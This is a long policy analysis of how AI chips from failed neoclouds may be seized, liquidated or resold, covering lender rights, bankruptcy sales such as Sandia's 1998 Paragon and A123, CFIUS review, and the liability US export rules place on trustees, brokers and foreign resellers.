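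Falling GPU prices alone may not lead lenders to seize chips. Compute Law Blog describes lenders demanding more collateral when prices drop and seizing the chips if the borrower can't provide it. However, Wing VC searched the contract for CoreWeave's $2.6 billion loan of August 2026 and found no mention of an appraisal, a loan-to-value ratio, an orderly liquidation or remarketing. Under a contract like that, lenders are more likely to seize the chips after a missed payment or the loss of a customer, and they would have no agreed plan for selling them.

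Lenders often have a claim on the subsidiary's shares as well as its chips. They can take or sell the shares, which changes who controls the chips without moving them or changing their legal owner.

### Germany and Singapore

When a solvent German company is liquidated, its former managing directors usually serve as liquidators. They must give creditors a year to come forward before paying the owners what remains, so they can take their time. They also probably remember what they told the supplier when they bought the chips. If Genesis Cloud was solvent, the seller of its H100s may have been better informed than most.

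Insolvency replaces these insiders with a court-appointed administrator. Munich Startup (2024) describes a preliminary phase in which the administrator protects the company's assets and looks for investors or buyers. Once the main proceedings open, the administrator normally sells equipment in the company's possession even if a lender has a claim on it, and passes the proceeds to the lender after deducting a share for costs. An American lender used to repossessing collateral would have much less control over who bought the equipment.

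Singapore gives lenders more freedom, because a secured lender there can usually stay outside the liquidation and sell its collateral itself or through a receiver. Judicial management, a separate rescue procedure, puts such sales on hold. A Singaporean company may also end up in an American court, as Poolin did with its Texas sites.

Under US export rules, selling servers to a new end user in the same country counts as an in-country transfer in Germany or Singapore, but not in the United States. A German or Singaporean liquidator is therefore more likely than an American one to make a local sale that those rules cover, and is also less likely to know about them.

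### xAI's $5 billion loan and the right to rent out Colossus

Lenders don't have to sell chips if they can rent them out. The best-known example is a $5 billion debt package that Morgan Stanley arranged for xAI in June 2025, which Fortune described as a mixture of loans and secured notes. xAI's main cluster at the time was Colossus in Memphis, with 200,000 GPUs. McNulty reports that the contract allowed the lenders to take over Colossus after a default and rent it to other AI companies until they recovered their money.

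The contract is not public, so the claim rests on McNulty's account. The debt has also been repaid, without the lenders taking any chips. SpaceX bought xAI in February 2026 and used a $20 billion bridge loan to pay off $17.5 billion of borrowing by xAI and the social network X, according to The Next Web's *SpaceX used a $20 billion bridge loan to slash Musk’s debt costs*. Reuters, which saw part of SpaceX's stock market filing, counts three xAI borrowings among the five debts that the loan replaced. McNulty's article appeared in May 2026, two months after Bloomberg's *Musk’s X, xAI to Repay $17.5 Billion Debt as SpaceX IPO Nears* (2026) reported the coming repayment, but it treats the takeover right as still in force.

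McNulty's argument about what the lenders would have received is still useful. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, it recorded 220 failures of GPUs or their memory in 54 days. At the same rate, a cluster of 200,000 GPUs would have about 50 such failures a day. The borrower employs the people who know which racks overheat and which cooling loops leak, and they may quit when it stops paying them. An investment fund that took over Colossus would have needed to keep those employees or hire an operator within days.

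xAI's later cluster, Colossus 2, has a different structure. A separate company backed by investors, Nvidia among them, was to buy the GPUs and lease them to xAI for five years. If xAI stopped paying rent, that company would already own the chips and would need no foreclosure to get them. But the chips would be in a building that belonged to xAI. Longport, a brokerage platform, points out that it is unclear whether other customers would take them and that moving them would be expensive.

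### Three outcomes for the chips

Whichever procedure applies, either a buyer takes over the failed neocloud's whole site, the lender keeps the cluster running, or someone disconnects the servers and sells them in lots.

| | Site sold whole | Lender keeps it running | Servers sold in lots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seller | The company's managers, a trustee, or a lender selling the subsidiary | None at first; later the lender | A trustee or lender, often through a broker |
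| What the seller is likely to know about export rules | Most, if the original staff and files are still there | Has lawyers, but no experience of screening chip buyers | Least, and perhaps only a list of serial numbers |
| Time to sell | 30 to 90 days in a fast court sale | No deadline while rent covers costs | Weeks, if a landlord wants the space back |
| Do the chips move? | Not at first | Not while it lasts | Yes |

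The first two bring higher prices. Wing VC estimates that a two- to three-year-old cluster is worth 50% to 70% of its original cost if a buyer takes it over running, and plausibly 30% to 50% if the seller has to break it up in a hurry. Breaking up a cluster that cost $1 billion therefore loses about $200 million of its value, not counting what the buyer pays to install the machines elsewhere.

The lender may not care about all of that $200 million. Suppose it lent $700 million, which the borrower was repaying in equal parts over five years, in line with the recent preference for loans that are fully repaid before the chips are old. After two years the borrower still owes $420 million. A running sale at $500 million or more would cover that. A break-up sale would also cover it at the top of Wing VC's range, but would leave the lender up to $120 million short at the bottom. Anything above $420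 million goes to other creditors or the borrower, so a lender that expects a break-up sale to raise that much has little reason of its own to wait for a better offer.

Experts quoted in *What happens if your neocloud fails?* (Kulp, 2026) expect a failed neocloud's machines to keep running under a new owner. McDonald thinks the assets would change hands and "probably be repriced" but would not go away. Hoffman expects a "typical restructuring" with little effect on customers. Their advice is for companies that rent from neoclouds, and it fits late 2026, when computing capacity is hard to find.

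Even when a site is sold whole, the chips may not stay in it. Feeley argues that the valuable part of a failed neocloud is its connection to the power grid, because a buyer without one may wait about five years to get it. Nvidia seems to agree. In August 2026 it guaranteed up to $105 billion of value in data centers planned for OpenAI, but Wing VC found that the guarantee covers the buildings and power equipment, not Nvidia's own hardware. Someone who buys a site for its electricity may well replace three-year-old GPUs with new ones. The old chips would then reach the second-hand market a few months after the bankruptcy, sold by a solvent company without court supervision.

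Many neoclouds rent space in somebody else's data center, so a lender that takes their servers gets no building or power supply with them. The lender can keep the servers running only if the landlord accepts a new tenant, and a landlord with a better-paying customer waiting will want them out, as some of Megaspeed's landlords apparently did. The companies most likely to fail are small neoclouds with expensive debt and rented space, so their chips are also the most likely to be removed and sold in lots.

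Auctioning loose servers carries a further risk, because a smuggler may be able to pay the most. A smuggler who can sell a server of eight A100s in China for $82,000, spends $5,000 on transport and loses a quarter of all shipments can pay up to $56,500 for it and break even (0.75 × 82,000 − 5,000). That is 14% more than the full asking price of the cluster on eBay, which works out to $49,750 per server. If the servers were instead sold as a running cluster in Texas, the smuggler would have no use for the working setup and would have to outbid companies that do.

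### Whether contracts or court orders restrict the buyer

A lender could reduce this risk by requiring in the loan contract that any sale after a default go to a buyer with a verified end use, and a court could put the same condition in its bidding rules. No loan contract or sale order for AI chips is known to include such a clause. Loan contracts generally require the borrower to obey sanctions and other laws, but that requirement does not bind whoever buys the chips after a default. Wing VC searched the CoreWeave contract only for terms about valuing the hardware, so its search does not show whether the contract mentions export controls.

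The closest example is a loan that bankers were still trying to design. 9fin, a news service on debt markets, reports a possible loan of $3 billion to $4 billion for GPUs in an Indonesian data center whose users include Chinese companies. The bankers didn't know how to structure a claim on chips that some of the users could not legally buy. If the data center failed, those users would be among the obvious buyers because they already depend on the machines, but the lenders would have to turn them away. These bankers saw the problem before lending, but for most chip-backed loans already made, whoever has to sell the chips may be the first to consider it.

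### The search for a documented case

Genesis Cloud's liquidation, the miners' bankruptcies and the known smuggling prosecutions include no example of GPUs going from an insolvent owner or a repossessing lender to a country under US restrictions. Even Chatham House's *How an AI bubble bursting could erode US tech dominance* (2025), a commentary on how China could gain from a crash, does not mention the possibility. It predicts that cheap Chinese AI models would win customers from American companies in financial trouble, and mentions black markets only as a weakness of export controls in general.

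The main reason for the lack of cases may be that few owners of AI chips have failed. A diverted chip would also be hard to notice, because a US court file names the first buyer but not the second, and a lender's private sale may leave no public record. The broadest public record of used data center GPU sales that Wing VC could find covers 10,911 chips and $26.3 million over three years. The A100 cluster that Core 4 listed on eBay in October has nearly as many chips, and its asking price is more than twice that total.

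## Two earlier sales of sensitive equipment: a Sandia supercomputer and A123 Systems

There is no documented case of a failed company's AI chips reaching a restricted country, but American sellers have sold other sensitive equipment under pressure to get a good price. In 1998 Sandia National Laboratories, a government nuclear weapons laboratory run by a contractor, sold a surplus supercomputer to a California company whose owner turned out to be a Chinese citizen. In 2012 a bankruptcy court approved the sale of A123 Systems, a battery maker with military customers, to the Chinese car parts company Wanxiang. A judge, a federal review committee and dozens of members of Congress watched the A123 sale, but hardly anyone examined the Sandia sale until a reporter called about it.

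### A supercomputer for $30,888

Sandia bought the Intel Paragon in July 1993 for $9.554 million, and a year later it was the fastest computer in the world, according to TOP500's *Intel XP/S 140 Paragon*. By 1998 Sandia had a machine 15 times as powerful. Sandia took apart about two-thirds of the Paragon and offered the pieces for sale, keeping the rest, including the disks that had held classified data. It received only one bid, for $2,550, and rejected it.

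A second attempt brought a bid of $30,888 from EHI Group USA of Cupertino, California, which Sandia accepted on September 29, 1998. This sum comes from the U.S. Department of Energy Office of Inspector General's *Inspection of the Sale of a Paragon Supercomputer by Sandia National Laboratories* (1999). Sandia's director told Congress the price was $30,800 in *Statement of C. Paul Robinson* (Robinson, 1999), and an Energy Department official told Congress it was $30,088 in *Statement of Dr. Gilbert Weigand* (Weigand, 1999). The inspector general's staff had the sale file, so their figure is the safest to use.

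The machine sold for less than 1% of its original price but was still far too fast to export freely. Export rules then measured computer speed in millions of theoretical operations per second, and the limit was 2,000. Sandia's chief information officer put the reassembled Paragon at 190,000. Even if that figure described the whole machine and EHI got only two-thirds of it, the parts sold would have had about 60 times the speed limit.

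### The review that Sandia skipped

Energy Department rules required laboratories to document an evaluation of the risks to national security and nonproliferation before disposing of "high risk" property, which by definition included export-controlled equipment. Earlier that year, Sandia's property administrator had asked a colleague about a different supercomputer, who said it was export controlled because of its speed, but not high risk. The administrator applied this contradictory answer to the Paragon.

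So nobody did the evaluation, and the sale never reached a senior manager. A Sandia senior vice president later called the sale "enormous stupidity" and said he would have refused it. The staff who handled surplus goods had learned to recognize weapon components but had paid little attention to computers.

An Energy Department review team concluded in September 1999 that Sandia had followed the high-risk procedures correctly. The inspector general disagreed three months later and has the better case, because the administrator conceded that anything export controlled is high risk.

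Sandia also cut short the 36 days in which other government bodies could claim the machine. It listed the Paragon for them on September 10, invited outside bids six days later and accepted EHI's after 19 days. Robinson told Congress that Sandia re-advertised the computer after no federal agency wanted it, but agencies had had only six days to claim it when Sandia invited outside bids. The 36 days did end before EHI took title on October 26.

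The laboratory wanted a good price, so it left about 130 unclassified disks unwiped. Wiping them would have reduced the Paragon to scrap or spare parts. Robinson complained that the disposal rules were written to maximize revenue and were vague about when a laboratory could hold back sensitive property. A bankruptcy trustee or a repossessing lender is in much the same position.

### Why a sale inside the United States raised an export question

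EHI was an American corporation and collected the computer in New Mexico, so the sale itself sent nothing abroad. A law firm that Sandia consulted in July 1999 concluded that such a sale could break the export rules only if the seller knew that the buyer meant to export the item illegally, or if the seller released controlled technology or source code to a foreign citizen in the United States. The rules treat such a release as an export to that person's home country (a "deemed export").

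The second possibility arose because Sandia had packed 34 manuals, guides and notes with the computer without reviewing them, and EHI's owner, Korber Jiang, was in the United States on a work visa. Officials later found the equipment apparently still in its shipping wrap, which would suggest that nobody had read the manuals. But Weigand testified that Jiang pointed out several manuals and binders that should not have been in the sale, so Jiang had presumably seen some of them. The Commerce Department was still investigating when the inspector general reported in December 1999.

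Sandia said it had no idea that Jiang might export the machine. Intel had more reason to suspect it. In July 1998 Jiang asked Intel for Paragon parts, supplied incorrect serial numbers and confirmed that the parts were for two Paragons in China, which the Commerce Department had allowed Intel to export for oil exploration. The parts would not have fitted either machine. Intel stopped dealing with him in August, and on September 2 EHI approached Sandia, which did not know that Intel had refused him. A company on Nvidia's internal "no-sell" list could likewise turn to a second-hand seller that does not know Nvidia has refused it.

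Intel's manager for supercomputers emailed his suspicions to Sandia on December 7, 1998. The property administrator received the email that day, but Sandia did nothing and later called the warning "unsupported speculation". An employee raised the matter again in June 1999. An export-control official checked the buyer against government lists and considered telling counterintelligence, but went on vacation before doing so.

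Sandia acted after a television reporter called on July 13. The next day it phoned Jiang and learned that he was a Chinese citizen, and on July 16 officials found the computer in storage in California. EHI asked for $1.4 million, but Sandia bought the computer back on July 21 for $88,888, nearly three times what it had sold it for ten months earlier.

No evidence shows that Jiang tried to export the Paragon. The requests to Intel suggest that he had a customer in China, and the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Buys Back Computer Sold to Chinese Man* reported that he exported American goods there. However, Intel's staff denied telling Sandia that this machine was going to China.

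Afterwards, Sandia stopped disposing of export-controlled property until the Energy Department approved new procedures. Any disposal of a high-performance computer would need the department's agreement, and Sandia's export-control staff would have to approve an item before it left the federal government. Robinson also suggested a rule requiring laboratories to destroy such equipment instead of selling it. But in 2023 the department's inspector general found that Brookhaven, another of its laboratories, had not adequately classified sensitive property, according to Government Executive's *National lab isn’t properly tracking sensitive and high-risk property, OIG says* (2023).

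Private sellers would also face one of Sandia's difficulties. Sandia believed that civil rights law prevented it from turning away an American company because of its owner's nationality, although its lawyer was unsure. The inspector general asked the department's general counsel whether contractors could even ask about foreign ownership.

### How the court sold A123

A123 Systems made lithium-ion batteries in Massachusetts and Michigan for cars, power grids and the military. It had won a federal grant of up to $249.1 million. In August 2012 Wanxiang agreed to pay as much as $465 million for 80% of the company. The deal collapsed, reportedly because of opposition in the US government, and A123 filed for chapter 11 on October 16, according to Gardner Business Media's *Wanxiang Group Wins Auction for Battery Maker A123*.

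The company then went through a section 363 sale. Johnson Controls, an American car parts maker, opened the bidding with $125 million for the automotive business. Judge Kevin Carey approved paying Johnson Controls a $2.5 million breakup fee and $3 million for expenses if it lost the auction, according to the American Bankruptcy Institute's *A123 Receives Court Approval to Hold Dec. 6 Auction*.

At the auction, Johnson Controls bid for A123's automotive and government businesses, and Japan's NEC bid for the grid and commercial ones. Wanxiang offered more for nearly all of A123's assets, and Johnson Controls (2012) announced on December 9 that it had declined to match the offer. Carey approved the sale for about $256.6 million on December 11, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Court OKs firm's sale to China* (2012). The hearing took place 56 days after A123 filed for bankruptcy, almost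 the same interval as in the 2026 sale of the bitcoin miner Poolin's Texas sites.

The government business, which had sensitive contracts with the US military, went to Navitas Systems of Illinois for $2.25 million. Financier Worldwide's *Former A123 Systems wins court approval of bankruptcy plan* attributes its exclusion from the sale to Wanxiang to anxiety in Congress. *The Dog that Didn't Bark* (2013), a memo by the law firm Cleary Gottlieb, says that the split was most likely meant to ease approval of the foreign buyer, but that outsiders did not know whether officials had asked for it. The unit brought in less than 1% of the total price, and Wanxiang still got A123's factories, customer contracts and technology.

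### How the foreign-investment review ran beside the court

The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) is a group of federal agencies, chaired by the Treasury, that examines foreign takeovers of US businesses for risks to national security. It can clear a deal, demand conditions or recommend that the president block it. Carey's approval did not bind the committee, which had no role in setting the price.

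Associated Press' *A123 Wins Bankruptcy Court Approval Of Asset Sale* reports that the initial 30-day period of the CFIUS review was due to end on December 12, so the review must have begun around November 12, more than three weeks before Wanxiang won the auction. CFIUS then apparently used all of the further 45 days it had, which ran out over the weekend of January 26, and cleared the purchase on Monday, January 28. Wanxiang completed the purchase the next day, according to the Boston Globe (2013).

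Wanxiang agreed to set up a trust that would own and run A123 if the sale had to close before CFIUS decided. If CFIUS refused, the trust would sell the assets for Wanxiang's benefit. Wanxiang would therefore bear the risk of a refusal, and the creditors would not have to accept a lower American bid to avoid that risk. A similar trust could hold a neocloud's data center while officials examined a foreign buyer.

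Judge Carey also withheld Johnson Controls' breakup fee after the creditors suggested that the company was lobbying CFIUS to stop the sale. Johnson Controls later paid the estate $200,000 to settle claims over its bid, according to Gardner Business Media's *“Old A123” Wins Court Approval for Reorganization Plan*. Carey's suspicion was reasonable, since a losing bidder has a motive to exaggerate the danger of selling to a rival. But competitors may also know the most about the buyer, and the episode gives them a reason to keep quiet.

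### Whether CFIUS would see a sale of servers

A transaction otherwise subject to CFIUS review remains so when it arises from a bankruptcy or a default. The Treasury settled this in rules it published in the Federal Register in 2020. Some people in the market had treated bankruptcy as a loophole, according to King & Spalding's *CFIUS Bankruptcy Foreclosures and Debt Restructuring*.

The harder condition is that a foreign person must gain control of a US business. Assets can count as a business if somebody operates them as one in a particular place or for particular products. The Code of Federal Regulations gives examples, which were still in force in February 2026. In *Transactions that are covered control transactions*, a foreign company that buys only an empty warehouse has not bought a business, but one that also takes over the staff, customer list, equipment and software has. In *Transactions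 that are not covered control transactions*, a foreign company's purchase of inventory, land and machinery for export is also not covered.

No example mentions AI chips, so the last column below is an inference from the closest ones.

| What a foreign buyer or lender gets | Closest example in the rules | Would CFIUS have jurisdiction? |
|---|---|---|
| Servers alone, in one or more lots | Inventory and machinery bought for export | Probably not |
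| A running US cluster with its staff and customer contracts | The warehouse with its staff, customer list and equipment | Yes |
| A cluster shut down in bankruptcy, with key staff willing to return | An idle maker of armored vehicles in the same position | Probably |
| Title to a US neocloud's main assets after a default | A foreign bank taking a borrower's business | Yes, with an exception for some bank syndicates |
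| A data center business entirely outside the United States | A US company's foreign branch office | No |

The first row is less certain for a very large lot, because the buyer in the machinery example gets the goods from several separate sellers, whereas a neocloud's servers may be nearly everything one company owns. Another example covers a foreign buyer who takes tangible and intangible assets that the seller runs as a business, even if the buyer plans to use them abroad. A buyer who wanted only the hardware could avoid that result by leaving the contracts, staff and software behind.

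CFIUS could not have reviewed the Paragon sale even under its current rules. EHI would count as a foreign person if Jiang controlled it, even though it was incorporated in California, but 21 cabinets of parts with no staff or customers are not a business. CFIUS also would not review a sale to an American-owned broker who planned to resell abroad. Both sales would be matters for export control.

### Which sale a neocloud liquidation resembles

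The sale of a neocloud as a going concern to a foreign company would resemble the A123 sale. Small neoclouds in rented space are more likely to have their servers sold in lots, which would resemble the sale of the Paragon. Their liquidators would have fewer safeguards than Sandia, which had an export-control office, written rules on risky property and a property administrator who knew that the computer was controlled.

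A neocloud's servers would also be harder to recover than the Paragon. Sandia had to contact only one buyer, and the whole machine was in one place, but a neocloud's servers could go to dozens of buyers, each of whom could resell them within weeks. H100 servers would also be easier to repair, because China has shops that fix them. Jiang complained that the Paragon didn't work, and Jiang couldn't get parts from Intel, the only company likely to have them.

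Anyone selling H100s today has probably heard that the United States restricts their export, whereas few people disposing of old computers in 1998 expected a $30,888 lot to matter to national security. Bankruptcy judges could also learn to ask about export restrictions. *Preventing Foreign Adversaries from Exfiltrating National Security Technologies Through Bankruptcy Proceedings* (2020), a law journal article, mentions a pilot training program for them. Such training would not affect lenders' private sales of repossessed servers.

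## How US export rules apply to a resold or liquidated chip

A used AI chip is subject to the EAR on the same terms as a new one. The Bureau of Industry and Security claims authority in part 734 of the EAR over everything in the United States and all US-origin items "wherever located". The exclusions cover goods that other agencies control, published information, and printed matter, but not used goods.

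BIS's *General prohibitions and determination of applicability* lists five kinds of facts that determine a person's obligations: the item's classification, its destination, its end user, its end use and the person's own conduct. A chip's age, condition, price and number of previous owners are not among them. The sale of a used H100 requires a license only for certain destinations, end users or end uses.

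### Sales between foreigners

An H100 fabricated in Taiwan may not count as a US-origin item, but the EAR still cover it through the foreign direct product rule. That rule applies to certain goods made abroad with specified American technology or software, or in a plant whose main equipment was made with such technology. According to Morrison Foerster, the November 2026 licensing rule kept the foreign direct product rule's worldwide scope for advanced chips. A German company that bought a used H100 from another German company therefore needs a US license to send it to China, even if it has never dealt with an American supplier.

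According to Greenberg Traurig, the company that exports a chip from the United States or reexports it from a third country must apply for any required license, and recipients must also help prevent diversion. Under part 734, obeying a foreign country's rules does not excuse anyone from the American ones. But BIS depends on other governments to enforce its rules abroad. Its officials may investigate and check shipments there, following the host country's laws as far as possible.

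A sale within the United States normally needs no license. However, a denial order, which BIS issues to take away a person's export privileges, can also prohibit some transfers inside the country. A trustee selling to an American buyer therefore still has a reason to check whether the buyer is under one.

### Buyers with a Chinese parent

The license requirement for buyers with headquarters or an ultimate parent in Macau or a D:5 country dates from November 2023. BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirmed that the requirement covers "all destinations outside the United States" for the stronger controlled chips.

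Whether a liquidation sale needs a license can depend on where the chips are. If a liquidator in Munich sells H100s to the German subsidiary of a Chinese company, the sale is an in-country transfer that needs a license, and BIS reviews the application with a presumption of denial. A trustee in Texas could sell the same H100s to the group's American subsidiary without a license, but shipping them abroad later would require one, even if the subsidiary were only moving them to its own office in Dublin.

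The rule is less clear when a Chinese company buys a German neocloud's shares and leaves the servers where they are. The same company still uses them, so its new owner could argue that the end user has not changed. BIS could answer that the chips now serve a company with a Chinese parent. A lender selling a defaulted borrower's shares would face this question and should get an answer from BIS before the sale.

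The May 2026 guidance also states that it does not require genuine data center operators to stop the "ongoing use, storage, disposal, or servicing" of chips. It would be risky for a liquidator to read "disposal" as permission to sell. The statement covers operators whose activities otherwise comply with the EAR, and an unlicensed sale to another Chinese-owned company would not comply.

### What a seller has to know

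General Prohibition Ten, one of ten basic bans in the EAR, forbids anyone to deal in a controlled item if they know that a violation connected with it has occurred or is about to occur. The ban covers selling, buying, storing, using, financing, lending, transporting, servicing and disposing of the item, and no license exception applies. It also covers foreigners who had no part in the original export. BIS's *Activities involving items that may have been illegally exported* states this explicitly in a provision on goods sent to Libya.

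Under the export rules, knowledge includes both certainty and "an awareness of a high probability" that something is true or will happen, according to the definition BIS quoted in the Federal Register in 2004. Investigators can infer that awareness when a person consciously disregards known facts or willfully avoids them. BIS proposed that year to add a "reasonable person" standard and replace the phrase "high probability", but the old wording survived. A careless seller, such as a trustee who should have been suspicious but honestly wasn't, therefore has a better defense than the proposed wording would have allowed.

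A seller who ignores a warning faces more legal risk. Unisol, for example, had received a letter saying that its cameras were controlled. The law firm GW Thompson Law argues that the letter gave Unisol knowledge of that fact, or else that ignoring it was willful avoidance. By the same reasoning, Sandia would have been exposed to liability if the buyer of its Paragon supercomputer had exported it after Intel's email arrived. Lawyers writing on NYU law school's Compliance & Enforcement blog expect officials to rely heavily on the "high probability" wording, because prosecutors have long used the same concept in foreign bribery cases.

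The standard is stricter for whoever ships the chip. Most export controls impose strict liability, according to Greenberg Traurig, so an exporter that ships without a required license has broken the rules even if it never suspected a problem. The firm puts the maximum civil penalty at about $370,000 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. For an H100 server priced at $245,000, as in Megaspeed's records, the maximum would be $490,000. Criminal liability requires a willful violation and can bring 20 years in prison.

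A domestic seller's liability depends on what it knows, while the exporter is liable for the shipment itself. A server can therefore pass lawfully through several American owners, each knowing little about the next, with the legal risk left to the last owner.

The EAR's record-keeping rules offer less protection than they could because they cover exports and related transactions. A broker who buys and sells a server entirely within the United States, and has no reason to expect an export, generally has no duty under the EAR to preserve the server's history. Where the rules do apply, export records must be kept for five years, and that period restarts if the parties learn of a later reexport or diversion. Failing to keep the records is a violation.

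### Warning signs at a liquidation sale

Under BIS's "Know Your Customer" guidance, exporters may normally rely on what a customer tells them, with no general duty to check it, unless something suspicious, a "red flag", comes to their attention. They must then make inquiries, and if the answers do not explain the problem, they should either drop the sale or take the matter to BIS. They must not avoid learning inconvenient facts, for example by telling sales staff not to discuss the final destination.

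BIS's *Industry Guidance to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), issued that May, added 11 red flags for AI chips:

- The customer received no advanced chips before October 2022.
- It received some before then, but its purchases have since risen sharply.
- It gives a residential address for more chips than one person would use.
- It has little or no online presence, or its English website differs suspiciously from the version in another language.
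- The final delivery address is unknown, or the seller can't establish where the customer or its ultimate parent has its headquarters.
- The consignee is in a line of business, such as freight forwarding, that has no use for many AI chips.
- The customer shares an address, or nearly does, with a party on a US restricted list.
- The end user's address is a law office, virtual office or shipping company.
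- The purchaser is in a country that requires a license.
- The data center can't confirm that it has the power, cooling and space to run the chips.
- A cloud provider can't confirm that its users are not Chinese companies.

Several of these expressly apply to domestic customers. BIS also recommends checking when a new customer was incorporated and who owns it, and asking for a written end-use certificate before doing business. For data centers, it suggests visiting the site or using an independent auditor, and looking more closely at sites of 10 megawatts or more.

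These signs were designed for sales of new chips by their makers and distributors, and some work badly for used ones. Almost any neocloud founded after 2022 shows the first sign. A used-server broker will often show the fifth, because it may not yet know who its customer will be. BIS's suggested certificate lets a buyer state that it will hold the chips as stock, or that it will resell them and to whom. A broker can therefore complete the form honestly by writing "stock", and the seller still won't know who the end user will be.

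The older, general red flags are also less useful in a liquidation. They include a buyer who offers cash for an expensive item when the terms call for financing, and a buyer who declines installation. A trustee wants cash and is usually selling loose servers without installation, so ordinary bidders behave much as smugglers would. A better test is whether the buyer's data center exists and can run the machines, but someone has to visit it to check. Company-1 in the Super Micro case allegedly answered questions about its data center space with false leases.

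BIS's most relevant warning for hardware already abroad is that if a seller has reason to think an earlier owner needed a license and did not get one, it must resolve the matter before selling or servicing the item. An estate that has lost its export papers can't easily do so. Missing papers alone do not prove a violation, however, and a busy liquidator may persuade itself that there was none.

### Trustees, lenders and the bankruptcy court

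A trustee who sells servers to a buyer inside the United States is not an exporter, but one who ships them abroad is and must get any license the shipment needs. If a foreign buyer arranges its own transport, the trustee is still the exporter under the EAR and remains responsible for the license, unless the buyer accepts that responsibility in writing and appoints an agent in the United States. The same rules apply to a lender selling repossessed servers.

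BIS's *Enforcement and Protective Measures* forbids any "person" to sell, finance or dispose of an item with knowledge of a violation, and makes no exception for trustees or lenders. It also forbids causing, permitting or approving a violation. A lender that knowingly lets a borrower sell collateral to a smuggler could therefore be liable even if the lender never handles the servers.

A seller's knowledge is harder to determine in a bankruptcy. BIS says that an employee's knowledge can count as the company's. In a chapter 11 case run by the existing managers, what the staff know still counts as the company's knowledge. It is less certain whether a court-appointed trustee inherits that knowledge, especially if the staff have left. The safest course is to read the company's files before selling anything.

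If the trustee finds evidence that some of the servers were exported unlawfully and later returned, the trustee may not sell them without permission from BIS, although the EAR do not require a person to report somebody else's violation. The company can disclose the violation to BIS, which reduces the likely penalty, and request that permission. It has 180 days after its first notice to submit a full account. A fast court sale takes 30 to 90 days, so the servers may be sold before the account is finished unless the trustee withdraws them from the sale.

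The EAR also treat statements made to BIS as continuing, and whoever made them must report any material change. If a failed neocloud had told BIS that it would use the chips itself, a plan to sell them is plainly such a change, and a company still under its own management should report it. The regulation does not say whether this duty passes to a trustee, but a trustee would be wise to report the change too.

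A "free and clear" sale under section 363(f) of the Bankruptcy Code removes other people's interests in a server, but an export restriction is not such an interest. It limits what any owner may do with the server, so it still applies to the buyer. This follows from the wording of the two laws, although no court appears to have decided the point for AI chips. The outcome is less certain if the government could seize the server because someone had already smuggled it. Forfeiture is a claim to the property itself, so lawyers could argue over whether the sale order ended it.

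The bankruptcy stay on creditors does not stop criminal prosecutions or the government's use of its regulatory powers. BIS could almost certainly continue an investigation, refuse a license or issue a denial order, but it could not simply collect a fine from the estate. In a chapter 7 liquidation, fines for conduct before the bankruptcy are generally paid after the claims of ordinary unsecured creditors, who are seldom paid in full. The risk of a fine therefore does little to deter a company that is already insolvent, though the people running it could still face prison.

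**License conditions.** General Prohibition Nine forbids anyone from violating the terms of a license. A company can't transfer its export license without BIS's written approval, so a buyer of a German neocloud's servers doesn't automatically get the neocloud's license. Whether a condition in that license also binds the buyer depends on how BIS worded it. If the license forbade resale without permission, the neocloud or its liquidator would violate it by selling without permission, and a buyer who knew about the violation would violate General Prohibition Ten. A buyer who didn't know would still have to follow the ordinary chip rules when shipping or reselling the servers.

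General Prohibition Ten applies only to people who know about an earlier violation. Greenberg Traurig warns that chips may carry the "taint" of such a violation, which could wrongly suggest that a smuggled chip is unlawful in anybody's hands. The firm's advice to check everyone in the chain of custody and get the license details in writing is still sound. A buyer who does this can more easily show that it did not avoid learning about a violation.

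### One server sold five times

Suppose a trustee in Texas sells a server with eight H100s in December 2026. A US broker buys it and resells it to the American subsidiary of a Chinese company. The subsidiary later pays the broker a commission to sell it to a German firm. The German firm sells it to a reseller in Dubai, who sends it to a buyer in Shenzhen. Nobody is on a restricted list, and each seller has no idea what the next owner will do.

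| Sale | License needed? | Who must apply | Who might notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trustee to US broker | No | Nobody | The court and creditors, who are mainly interested in the price |
| Broker to the Chinese company's US subsidiary | No | Nobody | Probably only the two companies |
| Broker, for the subsidiary, to the German firm | No, unless the firm has a parent in a D:5 country or Macau, or plans a restricted use | The subsidiary or broker, whichever controls the shipment | US customs, from the export filing |
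| German firm to Dubai reseller | Yes | The German firm | German customs, which enforces German and EU rules |
| Dubai reseller to Shenzhen buyer | Yes, and BIS presumes that it will refuse | The reseller | Perhaps nobody |

The trustee complies with the EAR without asking the broker anything, as long as nothing suggests that someone plans an unlawful export. Although the buyer in the second sale has a Chinese parent, the sale needs no license while the server stays in the United States. BIS's guidance recommends that the broker tell the subsidiary about the export restrictions and get a certificate of end use, but skipping both steps does not necessarily break a rule.

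*Regional stability*, the rule's text on the government's eCFR site as of June 2026, also excludes "deemed exports" from the main license requirement for AI chips. The manuals packed with Sandia's supercomputer raised the problem of deemed exports. Because of the exclusion, letting a Chinese engineer work on the server in Texas would not by itself trigger that requirement.

The third sale is the first that the US government has a regular chance to see, because the exporter files details of the shipment, including the item's classification and the recipient. The exporter must also check who owns the German firm, since a sale to an ordinary German company needs no license but a sale to one with a Chinese parent does. A November rule (BIS, 2026) replaced the unenforced worldwide license requirement with the older requirement for listed groups of countries.

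Those groups include the United Arab Emirates, so the German firm breaks the law if it sends the server to Dubai without a license. The firm ought to know this, because American exporters of listed goods must print a notice on the invoice saying that the buyer may not resell them contrary to US rules. If the firm reads the notice, it may realize that a reseller is unlikely to be the end user. BIS treats an order with an unknown final user as a red flag, particularly for advanced computing equipment. A small firm selling surplus servers may never have heard of BIS, but that would not excuse an unlicensed shipment.

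The Dubai reseller also needs a license and would almost certainly not get one. It is the owner least likely to apply. US officials may learn of the shipment only if they visit Dubai and find the server gone, or if someone later asks the manufacturer to service it. Nvidia and the server maker would then have to refuse, because they would know the server had reached China illegally.

All of this assumes that no seller knows about the next sale. If the broker had known from the start that the server would pass through Germany and Dubai on its way to Shenzhen, the third sale would have been an export to China, because only the final destination counts. If the trustee had known, even the sale to another American would have violated General Prohibition Ten. The same five sales could therefore involve two violations or five, depending on what the sellers knew. Investigators would have to prove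 that knowledge from emails, prices and unanswered questions, and sellers in this trade often have little reason to ask where the hardware is going.

### Whether used chips qualify for the H200 route to China

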